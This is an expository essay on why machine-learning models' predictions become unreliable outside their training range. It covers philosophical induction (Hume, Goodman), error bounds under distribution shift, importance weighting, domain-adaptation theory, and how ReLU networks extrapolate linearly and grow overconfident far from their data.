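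Ginjala and colleagues then doubled the training audio to 960 hours and made it more varied. This reduced but did not eliminate the seed's influence on the gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers. By contrast, going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the spread between runs by 37%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) considers what such variation means for medical imaging. If retraining a model can change its score, comparing one run of each model is not enough to show that one is better.

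Retraining with new seeds reveals only some of the underdetermination, because all the copies share an architecture and a way of representing inputs. Aguilar and colleagues ran their sine experiment with three seeds, and the raw-input network's error varied by only about 4 percentage points around 155.9%. The three runs were about equally wrong, so similar results from several copies are weak evidence that any of them is right.

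### Hume, Goodman and the appeal to simplicity

The philosopher David Hume made this argument in the eighteenth century. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he wrote that past experience gives certain information only about the objects and the period it covered. Bread has nourished people so far, but logic alone cannot justify the belief that the next loaf will, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because every argument from experience already assumes "that the future will be conformable to the past", and using one to prove that assumption would be circular.

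Hume's doubt is wider than premise 3, because it applies to the engineer's next drive at 35 km/h as well as to a first drive at 130 km/h. The usual assumption that new cases come from the training distribution justifies predictions about the drive at 35 km/h, but not about the one at 130 km/h. Past data cannot prove that assumption either.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman added the difficulty that the future can resemble the past in incompatible ways. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is the same as the evidence that all emeralds are grue. But the first emerald that a miner digs up in 2030 will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is. Neither hypothesis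 requires any emerald to change colour.

The objection to premise 3 is that simpler rules deserve more credence than other rules that fit the data equally well. Most people would say that "green" is simpler than "grue", for example, because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied that simplicity depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue if someone examines it before 2030 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" using a date: grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought we should favour words that people have often used in successful predictions, so his test depends on human practice rather than on the emeralds themselves.

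Which hypothesis looks simpler depends on how a model represents its inputs, just as it depends on the choice of language in Goodman's argument. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, x² is a straight line and 4^(x−1) is a curve. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, 4^(x−1) is the straight line and x² is the curve. In the engineer's case, too, the simpler hypothesis depends on the measure, since the straight line has the lower power of v but the true law has one constant instead of two.

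Simplicity still helps somewhat in choosing between rules. One way to measure a rule's simplicity is by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. By a standard theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes that length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the rule. A rule with thousands of arbitrary exceptions therefore counts as complicated in any ordinary language. But when two rules have programs of similar length, as x² and 4^(x−1) do, the choice of language can change which one is simpler, and forecasters usually have to choose between rules like these. The theorem also doesn't show that the simpler rule is more likely to be true.

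### Do the no-free-lunch theorems assume too much?

The best-known formal results about the need for inductive bias are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Suppose a classifier has to answer yes or no for ten inputs that were not in its training data. If all 1,024 possible sets of right answers are equally likely, whatever the training data were, any set of predictions will get five right on average. Every learning algorithm then does equally well on new inputs, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the training data suggest.

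Critics object that in real problems the right answers for different inputs are related. If they weren't, even interpolation would be hopeless, yet engineers interpolate successfully all the time. Aguilar and colleagues agree, but point out that their argument does not assume otherwise. It requires only two candidate rules, and both can be smooth, as the sine wave and the polynomial are.

Smoothness justifies interpolation because a smooth rule cannot vary much between two nearby measurements. It constrains the rule much less at a point far from all the measurements. A limit on how fast the rule can change would also limit how much two candidate rules can differ at 130 km/h, but that limit is an assumption that goes beyond the data. The objection therefore succeeds against a sweeping use of the no-free-lunch theorems but does not refute premises 1 to 3.

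### Known physics and symmetry

People can extrapolate successfully, often far beyond their data, when they know the law that governs the case. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, and brakes that apply a constant force remove energy in proportion to the distance travelled. An engineer who knows this can write distance = k·v², find k from a single test stop at 20 km/h, and predict the stopping distance at 130 km/h exactly, provided that the brakes do not overheat.

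Aguilar and colleagues tested this with real planets. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period, the time it takes to orbit its star, to its distance from the star and the star's mass. The researchers fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit at less than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun, then used them to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A linear fit to the logarithms of these quantities, the form that Kepler's law implies, had an error of 4.2% on the inner planets and 3.8% on the outer ones. A neural network given the raw distances and masses had an error of 6.9% on the inner planets and 79.0% on the outer ones.

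A symmetry, meaning a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same, can help in a similar way. Hospitals stain tissue samples in slightly different colours, but the colour does not affect whether the tissue contains a tumour. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on slides from three hospitals. It ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one 99.8% of the time on new images from those hospitals, but only 75.4% on images from another hospital. Converting all the images to a common stain raised the second figure to 98.4%.

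These successes show that reliable extrapolation is possible. They are consistent with the argument's conclusion, because the engineer's physics and Kepler's law are inductive biases. These biases are better than most because they are supported by evidence from many other experiments, which was not in the training data. Their predictions still depend on whether the law holds at the new point, and it would not for a car whose brakes overheat.

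Knowing the right equation may not be enough either. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model and fitted the same model to the early case numbers. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. β and D can't be worked out separately from this growth rate. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. But at its peak, the first disease would infect 30% of the population at once, and the second 1.5%. In the paper's simulations, two sets of values that fitted the early cases equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow down the possible values with outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

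A partly right assumption can also do harm. In another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, the right answer was periodic in four directions. Outside the training range, a network with periodic inputs in all four had an error of 0.009, and one with raw inputs had an error of 0.353. Using periodic inputs in only three directions gave an error of 0.535, which was worse than using none. In a two-direction version, assuming a frequency 10% too low gave a slightly smaller error than the true frequency inside the training range, but an error about 30 times larger outside it.

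### A few measurements just beyond the boundary

Rules that agree inside the range often make different predictions just outside it, so a little data from there can do more to tell them apart than any amount from inside. Suppose the engineer's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 m. No number of drives up to 50 km/h can reveal whether the brakes overheat, but at 60 km/h the two rules' predictions differ by 5 m. Aguilar and colleagues show that the same formula gives the success rate of the best test outside the range, with ε replaced by the gap between the rules at the new points. For a single drive at 60 km/h, that rate is Φ(2.5), or more than 99%.

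They also tried this on the sine wave, with four candidate ways of representing the input, one of them periodic. Cross-validation inside the training range selected the periodic one in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Selecting by the error on a narrow strip just beyond the range gave the periodic one in all 300. This is good evidence that data from just outside the training range are valuable when the right rule is among the candidates, but the test didn't cover cases where nobody has thought of the right rule.

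Premise 3 concerns tests inside the range, so it survives this objection, but it matters less in practice when someone can collect a few points outside the range. Those points can distinguish only between rival models whose predictions differ there. An engineer who tests a car at 60 km/h would discover that its brakes overheat above 50 km/h, but not that they overheat above 70. The engineer can then drive faster, whereas a forecaster choosing between rival curves fitted to AI progress may have to wait for the next systems.

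## How error can grow with distance

Calculating a model's error at a new point requires knowing the right answer there. But if we make an assumption about the true rule, we can often calculate how large the error could be, or how uncertain the prediction is. Depending on the assumption, the possible error a short way outside the data may be no larger than inside, or thousands of times larger.

### When the model has the right form

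In the most favourable case, the true relationship is a straight line and noise is the only source of error. Suppose n measurements are evenly spaced between x = −1 and x = 1, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error at x is the typical size of the fitted line's error there, over many repetitions of the measurements.

At x = 0 the height of the fitted line is the average of the measurements, so its standard error is σ/√n. The slope has variance σ²/Σxᵢ², which is 3σ²/n because x² averages 1/3 over the range. A slope error has x times the effect at x, and the errors in height and slope are independent, so their variances add:

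$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{1+3x^2}$$

The standard error is twice as large at the edge of the data as at the centre, 5.3 times as large at x = 3 and 17 times as large at x = 10. The same formula applies to a straight line fitted to past AI systems spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^20 to 10^26 training operations. A system with 10^28 operations is at x = 5/3, where the standard error is 3.1 times as large as at the centre. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, finds similar growth with distance for linear models with many inputs.

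More data shrinks the standard error by the same factor everywhere, but the formula assumes that a straight line is the right form. Suppose the engineer makes 100 test drives at speeds spread evenly between 20 and 50 km/h, with measurement errors of 1 m, and fits three curves. On the scale above, 80 km/h is x = 3 and 130 km/h is x = 6.3.

| Curve | Standard error at 35 km/h (m) | At 80 km/h (m) | At 130 km/h (m) | Systematic error at 130 km/h |
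|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b·v | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 45 m too short |
| a + b·v + c·v² | 0.15 | 3.0 | 13 | none |
| k·v² | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.2 | none |

The straight line has the smallest standard error at 130 km/h but by far the largest actual error. With a million drives, its standard error would be about a centimetre, but its prediction would still be 45 m too short. The second curve includes the true law as a special case, but fitting it requires estimating three constants from the drives, so noise alone can make its prediction wrong by 13 m. If the physics is known, only one constant has to be estimated, and the standard error falls to about a tenth of that.

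### Flexible curves

The more flexible a curve is, the less its behaviour inside the training range limits its behaviour outside it. For polynomials, the limit can be calculated exactly. If two polynomials of degree 5 never differ by more than 0.01 between −1 and 1, they can differ by as much as 3.62 at x = 2.

The worst case is a Chebyshev polynomial, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) builds these polynomials step by step, starting from T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x:

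$$T_d(x) = 2x\,T_{d-1}(x) - T_{d-2}(x)$$

At x = 2, the Chebyshev polynomials T₀ to T₅ equal 1, 2, 7, 26, 97 and 362. They all stay between −1 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so 0.01 × T₅ stays within 0.01 of zero in that range but reaches 3.62 at x = 2.

No polynomial of degree 5 that stays between −1 and 1 inside the range can be larger than T₅ at x = 2. Inside the range, T₅ swings between these two limits, touching them alternately at six points. If some polynomial p of degree 5 stayed within the limits but was larger at x = 2, we could scale it down to equal T₅ there, at 362. The scaled p would stay strictly inside the limits, so it would have to cross T₅ between each touching point and the next, which makes five crossings. The two would also meet at x = 2, which makes six meetings. But two different polynomials of degree 5 can meet at most five times, so p cannot exist.

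In the engineer's units, two such curves could agree to within a centimetre from 20 to 50 km/h but differ by 3.6 m at 65 km/h and by 34 m at 80 km/h. The difference can grow much faster for polynomials of higher degree. At x = 2, a difference of 0.01 inside the range can grow to only 0.02 for straight lines, but to 2,621 for polynomials of degree 10.

Similar limits hold for many smooth functions that aren't polynomials. An analytic function is one that a power series describes exactly around every point. Its exact values throughout an interval allow only one analytic continuation, whereas data usually leave the continuation open. However, *Analysis of the Ill-Conditioning of the Discrete Inverse Laplace transform* (2026) notes that tiny errors in the known values can grow dramatically in the continuation.

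In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) calculated how accuracy declines outside the range of the data. They fit a polynomial to measurements between −1 and 1. A higher degree follows the function more closely but amplifies the measurement errors more. At the degree that best balances these effects, the error at x is roughly the measurement error raised to a power. That power falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 at a distance that depends on how smooth the function is. For the function 1/(1 + x²), the power is 0.29 at x = 1.2, so measurements accurate to one part in a million give an error of about 0.017 (leaving out constants), roughly 17,000 times the measurement error. At x = 1.41, the power reaches 0 and the analysis no longer guarantees any accuracy.

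Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case. Averaging more measurements reduces the effect of random errors, but adding measurements stops helping after a point if the errors are systematic.

Under the stronger assumption that the function is analytic and bounded along a whole strip around the axis, it can be extrapolated to any distance, but the extrapolation loses accuracy. According to Trefethen's *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (2019), the number of correct digits shrinks like exp(−πx/2), where x is the distance in half-widths of the strip. Sixteen correct digits become about three at one half-width and less than one at two.

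### A limit on how fast the error can change

A much weaker assumption is that the model's error e(x) changes by no more than some constant L for each unit of distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If x₀ is a point where someone has measured the error, then

$$|e(x)| \;\le\; |e(x_0)| + L\,|x-x_0|$$

If a model's error can change by at most L per unit of distance between any two points, then its error at a new point is at most its error at a nearby point plus L times the distance between them. Averaging over many cases gives a similar limit for distributions. The average error on new data is at most the average error on old data plus L times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

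L is hard to choose. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the error of the engineer's original line changes by at most 0.15 m for each km/h, and it is zero at 50 km/h. With L = 0.15, the formula would give an error limit of 12 m at 130 km/h, but the actual error is 44 m because the gap between the line and the true law grows faster at high speeds. The correct value of L for speeds up to 130 km/h is 0.95, which gives a valid but loose limit of 76 m. The engineer could not have found that limit from the test drives.

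### Uncertainty that stops growing

Some models, such as Gaussian processes, become more uncertain with distance from their training data only up to a point. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions, called the prior, and updates it to fit the data. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs depend on each other. One common kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

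Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, and there is a single exact measurement, y at x = 0. The general formulas in *Regression* then reduce to

$$\text{prediction} = y\,e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - e^{-x^2}$$

The standard deviation is 0 at the measurement, 0.80 at a distance of 1 and 0.99 at a distance of 2, and it never exceeds 1. At a distance of 2 the measurement has little influence, and further out the model returns to its prior. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016), a work on molecular simulation, shows the same return to the prior with several noisy measurements.

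The actual error may keep growing after the stated uncertainty has levelled off. Suppose the engineer uses a Gaussian process whose correlations fade over about 15 km/h, with a prior mean of 6.5 m and standard deviation of 3 m to match the stopping distances in the tested range. At 130 km/h the model reverts to this prior and predicts 6.5 m. The true distance is 84.5 m, which is 26 standard deviations away.

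*Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (Ambrogioni, 2023) shows that every kernel that depends only on distance, and fades fast enough, pulls predictions far from the data back to the prior mean. In the paper's example, such a kernel would predict average college results for a girl who had very high grades in primary school, though it is safer to expect her to do well. In a test on stock prices, three standard kernels of this type had losses between 74 and 76, while three new ones that do not revert to the mean had losses between 4 and 10.

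A Bayesian straight-line model is also a Gaussian process, according to *Regression*. Its kernel doesn't fade with distance, so its uncertainty grows without limit. We can't tell from the training data which kernel is right far from that data, for the same reason we can't tell which of several rival curves is right.

### How much old data are worth elsewhere

Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, old cases can stand in for new ones if those that resemble the new data count for more. This is importance weighting. Each old case gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the old inputs and q that of the new ones. If ℓ(x) is the expected loss at x, then

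$$\int q(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx \;=\; \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx$$

so the weighted average loss on the old cases estimates the average loss on the new ones, without any new labels.

The drawback is that a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the average. As *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out, it then behaves as if it came from far fewer observations. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

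$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of cases, n, when all the weights are equal. If one case out of 100 weighs as much as the other 99 together, the effective sample size is about 4.

For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and δ, the weight is exp(δx − δ²/2). Its average over the old data is 1. To average its square, one can use the fact that e^(tx) averages e^(t²/2) when x is a standard normal variable. With t = 2δ, the average squared weight is e^(2δ²)·e^(−δ²) = e^(δ²). So for large samples

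$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

A million examples are worth about 368,000 at δ = 1, 18,000 at δ = 2, 123 at δ = 3, and less than one at δ = 4.

This measure may be too pessimistic. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that squaring the weights makes it sensitive to rare, very large ones. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that a sample of roughly exp(KL) is both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. For the normal distributions that is e^(δ²/2), or about 90 at δ = 3, which is only around the threshold where estimates begin to be accurate. The measure based on squared weights instead requires 8,100 real examples for each effective one. By either measure, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the square of the shift.

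Even irrelevant inputs can reduce the effective sample size. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) shows that, in the limit of large samples, adding an input can never increase it. If d independent inputs each shift by λ standard deviations, the effective sample size is the actual sample size multiplied by exp(−dλ²). If 784 independent pixels each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, a million images have an effective sample size of about 390, even if the shift has no bearing on what the images show.

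In one simulation, only the first input affected the right answer. Decision trees trained on a million examples with exact weights still became less accurate as irrelevant inputs were added. On ten real datasets, selecting the relevant inputs before weighting consistently gave lower errors than weighting with all the inputs. The risk is that a dropped input turns out to matter, as road wetness does for braking.

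Weighting also cannot add information about cases missing from the old data. If all the old drives were on dry roads, p is zero for a drive on a wet road, so its weight is undefined.

### Old error, divergence and the best joint rule

The best-known general bound on a classifier's error under distribution shift doesn't assume that the right answers stay the same. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the old distribution the source (S) and the new one the target (T). For any classifier h that the learner could choose,

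$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source, which a held-out test estimates.

The divergence term, d(S,T), measures how much the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree can change between the source and the target. It is twice the largest such change over all pairs of classifiers the learner could choose. A difference between source and target therefore affects d only if it could change some available classifier's answers. For example, if every old photograph has a red top-left pixel and every new one has a yellow pixel there, the total variation between them is 1, the maximum. But if none of the available classifiers use that pixel, the change in color adds nothing to d.

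The last term, λ, is the combined error on source and target of h*, the classifier that makes this sum lowest. λ is small only if a single classifier works well on both.

The proof has four steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong on a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½d.
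3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.
4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus the source and target errors of h*, which together are λ.

For example, if the source error is 2%, the divergence term is 5% and λ is 1%, the target error is at most 8%.

The divergence d can be estimated without labels, because checking whether two classifiers disagree requires only their answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. But λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data, because it includes an error rate on the target, which depends on the right answers. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped in the target. The photographs would be the same, so d would be zero, but a classifier with a 2% source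 error would have a 98% target error. The two errors would add up to 100% for every classifier, so λ would be 100%.

Labelled target cases would solve the problem, but they could also be used to measure the classifier's target error directly. The bound is most useful when there is independent reason to believe that λ is small, for instance because people agree on what a cat is in both photographs and cartoons.

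*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail even when the divergence is zero. Some methods train a network to represent source and target cases so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the features from one such network gave a much higher best joint error than those from an ordinary pretrained network. Presumably the training had discarded differences that the task needed.

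Some later bounds don't use λ. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes one that instead uses the error that the true labelling rule of one distribution would make on the other. This error still depends on the target's correct labels.

### Shifts in variables that nobody recorded

Importance weighting similarly fails to correct for differences in relevant variables that are missing from the data. Suppose 1% of the old drives and 30% of the new ones are on wet roads, but the engineer records only speed, which has the same distribution in both sets. Every weight is then 1, so weighting doesn't change the estimated error. If the engineer had also recorded the road surface, each old drive on a wet road would have had a weight of 30.

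Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far such an estimate can be from the true loss:

$$|\text{estimated loss} - \text{true loss}| \;\le\; \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

Two of the five factors, σ and ν, can be calculated from the available data. The factor σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the recorded variables, and ν² is the average squared weight, which also reduces the effective sample size. The other three factors depend on the missing variables. C_Y depends on how much these variables would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D depends on how much they would change the weights, and ρ depends on how closely those two effects are correlated. In the engineer's case all three would be large, because wet roads lengthen stopping distances and are much more common among the new drives.

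Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI language model. The source was MATH, a set of competition problems, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. The standard adjustment, which combines weights with a prediction of the loss, gave estimates that were too optimistic for both versions, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

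The weights depended on how the researchers turned each problem into numbers. With most of the simpler text representations, ν² was close to 1, so the original problems and those that required different reasoning looked like samples from nearly the same distribution. With GPT-4.1's own representation, ν² was much larger. Researchers can estimate how much a missing variable might matter by hiding a known one and measuring the effect, but the unknown variables may matter more.

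### Does error have to grow?

None of these results proves that a particular model's error must rise with distance. The standard error of a straight line comes closest, because it describes the typical error over many repetitions of the measurements, but a particular fitted line can still be exactly right at a point outside the data. For example, a line that is 0.1 too high at the centre and has a slope 0.05 too low crosses the true line at x = 2.

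The Chebyshev, Lipschitz and Ben-David results are upper limits on error. Two polynomials that differ by 0.01 inside the range can differ by 3.62 at x = 2, but they can also differ by 0.01 everywhere. The Gaussian process and the effective sample size show how little information the data give about distant cases, but a model can still be right about those cases. If an irrelevant pixel shifts by three standard deviations, a million images have an effective sample size of only 123 for importance weighting, but a classifier that ignores that pixel is as accurate as before.

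Error can also stay at zero at any distance. Two exact readings, 0 °C = 32 °F and 100 °C = 212 °F, determine the line °F = 1.8 × °C + 32. The line is still exact at a million degrees, because the relationship between the two scales is linear by definition. Given the same two readings, a Gaussian process whose kernel fades with distance would make predictions that return to its prior mean long before that.

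In other cases, error rises and then falls. Suppose a model has learned the length of the day in London from a week of measurements around midsummer, and predicts 16.6 hours for every date. Its prediction is wrong by almost nine hours in December but right again the following June, even though June is further from the data. The predictions of a Gaussian process whose kernel repeats every year would be most uncertain for December and almost certain for the following June.

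## What neural networks predict far from their data, and whether they signal it

Whether a model's error grows outside its training range depends on how the model continues the pattern. We can work this out exactly for one common type of neural network, which is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

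### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Three ReLU units are enough to predict the engineer's stopping distances well between 20 and 50 km/h:

$$\text{distance} = 2 + 0.25\max(0,v-20) + 0.1\max(0,v-30) + 0.1\max(0,v-40)$$

Each unit switches on at its own speed and makes the line steeper from there. The prediction is exact at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h, and off by at most 12.5 cm in between. Above 40 km/h all three units are on, so the slope stays at 0.45 m per km/h. At 130 km/h the network predicts 48.5 m, which is 36 m too short. More units would improve the fit inside the range, but even if the last segment matched the true curve's slope at 50 km/h, the network would predict only 52.5 m at 130 km/h.

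Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give the general argument, which applies to any number of units, layers and inputs:

1. For a given input, every unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, each layer only multiplies by constants and adds constants, and so does the whole network. Its output is therefore a linear function of the input plus a constant.
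2. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. There are finitely many patterns, so there are finitely many regions.
3. A ray from the origin cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later. It therefore crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region forever.
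4. From that point on, the network's output along the ray is exactly a straight line.

Networks with smooth units don't become exactly straight, but many come close. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 using GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At x = 200 the network's output was about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but 14 of the 15 trained networks contained units facing each way, so their outputs kept growing on both sides. A network of sigmoid units, which have an upper and a lower limit, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

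### When a straight continuation is right

The four steps show that a ReLU network eventually becomes linear, but not how soon. Xu and colleagues found in 2020 that this usually happens almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to networks' predictions just beyond that range, the lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, the slope along a ray approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

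Far from the data, such a network can be accurate only if the true function is also nearly linear along each ray from the origin. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has bends but is linear along every ray.

Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of network learns a linear rule everywhere if the data cover every direction from the origin and there are enough examples. Without that coverage, the network can fail even when the rule is linear. Suppose that stopping distance depended linearly on speed and on the slope of the road, and that all the test drives went uphill. A unit that switches on only downhill would output zero on every test drive. Small changes to its parameters would not affect the loss, so training would leave them at their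 random starting values, and the unit would distort every downhill prediction.

Guo, He and Morel (2026) created this fault on purpose in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*. They trained six ReLU units on the rule y = 2x + 1, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six units initially switched on at x = 1, the loss on test inputs fell steadily. In a second run with the same rule and training data, one unit initially switched on at x = 2, just beyond the data, so it received no training and the test loss stayed higher.

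### Building the difficult step into the network

A network can extrapolate a nonlinear rule if its designers build the nonlinear part into its structure. Xu and colleagues studied this in graph networks, which process points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. At each step, a small ReLU network combines each town's information with its neighbours' information.

A classic algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting town by repeatedly setting each town's distance to the smallest value of its neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting road. If one neighbour is 7 km from the start and 4 km from the town, and another is 5 km from the start and 8 km from the town, the town's distance is 11 km, the smaller of 7 + 4 and 5 + 8. If the graph network takes the minimum over neighbours by design, its small ReLU network only has to learn addition, which is linear and works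 equally well for distances a thousand times longer. The more usual design adds up the neighbours' contributions, so the ReLU network would have to learn the minimum itself, which it cannot extrapolate.

The experiments supported this analysis. Networks with a built-in minimum predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and road lengths that did not occur in training, while networks with the usual design did not. The choice of design mattered much less inside the training range, so ordinary test scores would have given little warning. The training graphs also had to be varied enough. When the task was to find the largest number of links at any point, networks with a built-in maximum had higher errors if they were trained only on rings, where every point has exactly two links.

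The nonlinear step can also go into the inputs, for example by giving the engineer's network v² instead of v. Xu and colleagues did this for bodies moving under gravity by supplying each pair's gravitational pull, calculated from masses and positions, and extrapolation improved.

Such structure helps only with the part of the problem it covers. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on 1/r², a function that depends only on the distance r from a centre. Networks that computed r exactly and learned the rest were about as accurate at new angles (an error of 0.046) as on familiar data (0.049). At new distances their error was 4.88, about twice that of ordinary networks.

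### Why confidence can rise far from the data

A classifier computes a score f for each of its K classes, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Far enough along a ray, every score of a ReLU classifier changes linearly, so the gap between the two leading scores grows linearly with distance unless their slopes are equal. With two classes and a gap of 0.5t at distance t, the confidence is 73% at t = 2, 99.3% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 20. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray if no two classes have identical slopes in the same region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only makes the same rise happen further from the data.

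They tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images by larger and larger factors. The median factor at which confidence reached 99.9% was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values in real images have a fixed range, but even after the researchers cut the enlarged values back to that range, both classifiers gave more than 98% of the noise images a confidence above 95%.

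Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect, as these average confidences show:

| Test images | MNIST classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Images from another collection | 49.2% (greyscale photographs) | 80.0% (house numbers) |
| Random noise | 46.3% | 82.5% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |

Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to give uncertain answers on noise, including noise adjusted to raise their confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on house numbers to 26.3% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary test images. But its confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different labels, was still 76.4%, and multiplying noise by a large enough factor still made the classifier nearly certain.

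### Drifting towards a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training labels, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For the engineer's stopping distances, with squared error as the loss, it is the average distance over the tested range, 6.5 m.

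The study covered eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions and several kinds of network, including transformers. The shifted inputs included noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. The researchers measured how unusual each test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant guess.

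Their explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the few directions that mattered in training. An unfamiliar image produces internal values that point partly in other directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this weakening grew from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are the same for every input. The researchers calculated the output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the best constant guess.

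The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different ways of being far from the training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs whose numbers grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles every score, so scaling up an image's pixel values strengthens the signal whatever the image shows. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what the images showed while keeping pixel values in their usual range, which weakens the signal. The same network can respond weakly to some unfamiliar inputs and strongly to others. In the table above, confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, though for the CIFAR-10 classifier it was still far above 10%. When someone searched for noise that would produce high confidence, confidence rose to 100%. Kang and colleagues also found that the drift does not hold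 for adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead a network.

Rocha and colleagues expect runaway predictions from networks that output an unrestricted number, especially those with few inputs. This fits the engineer's network, which has one input and predictions that grow forever. The researchers expect constant predictions from classifiers and from networks with normalization layers, which rescale internal values to a standard size. The softmax function can't fully explain the behavior of classifiers, though, because Hein and colleagues' classifiers used it too. Softmax keeps a probability from exceeding 100%, but the probability of a wrong class can still reach 99.9%.

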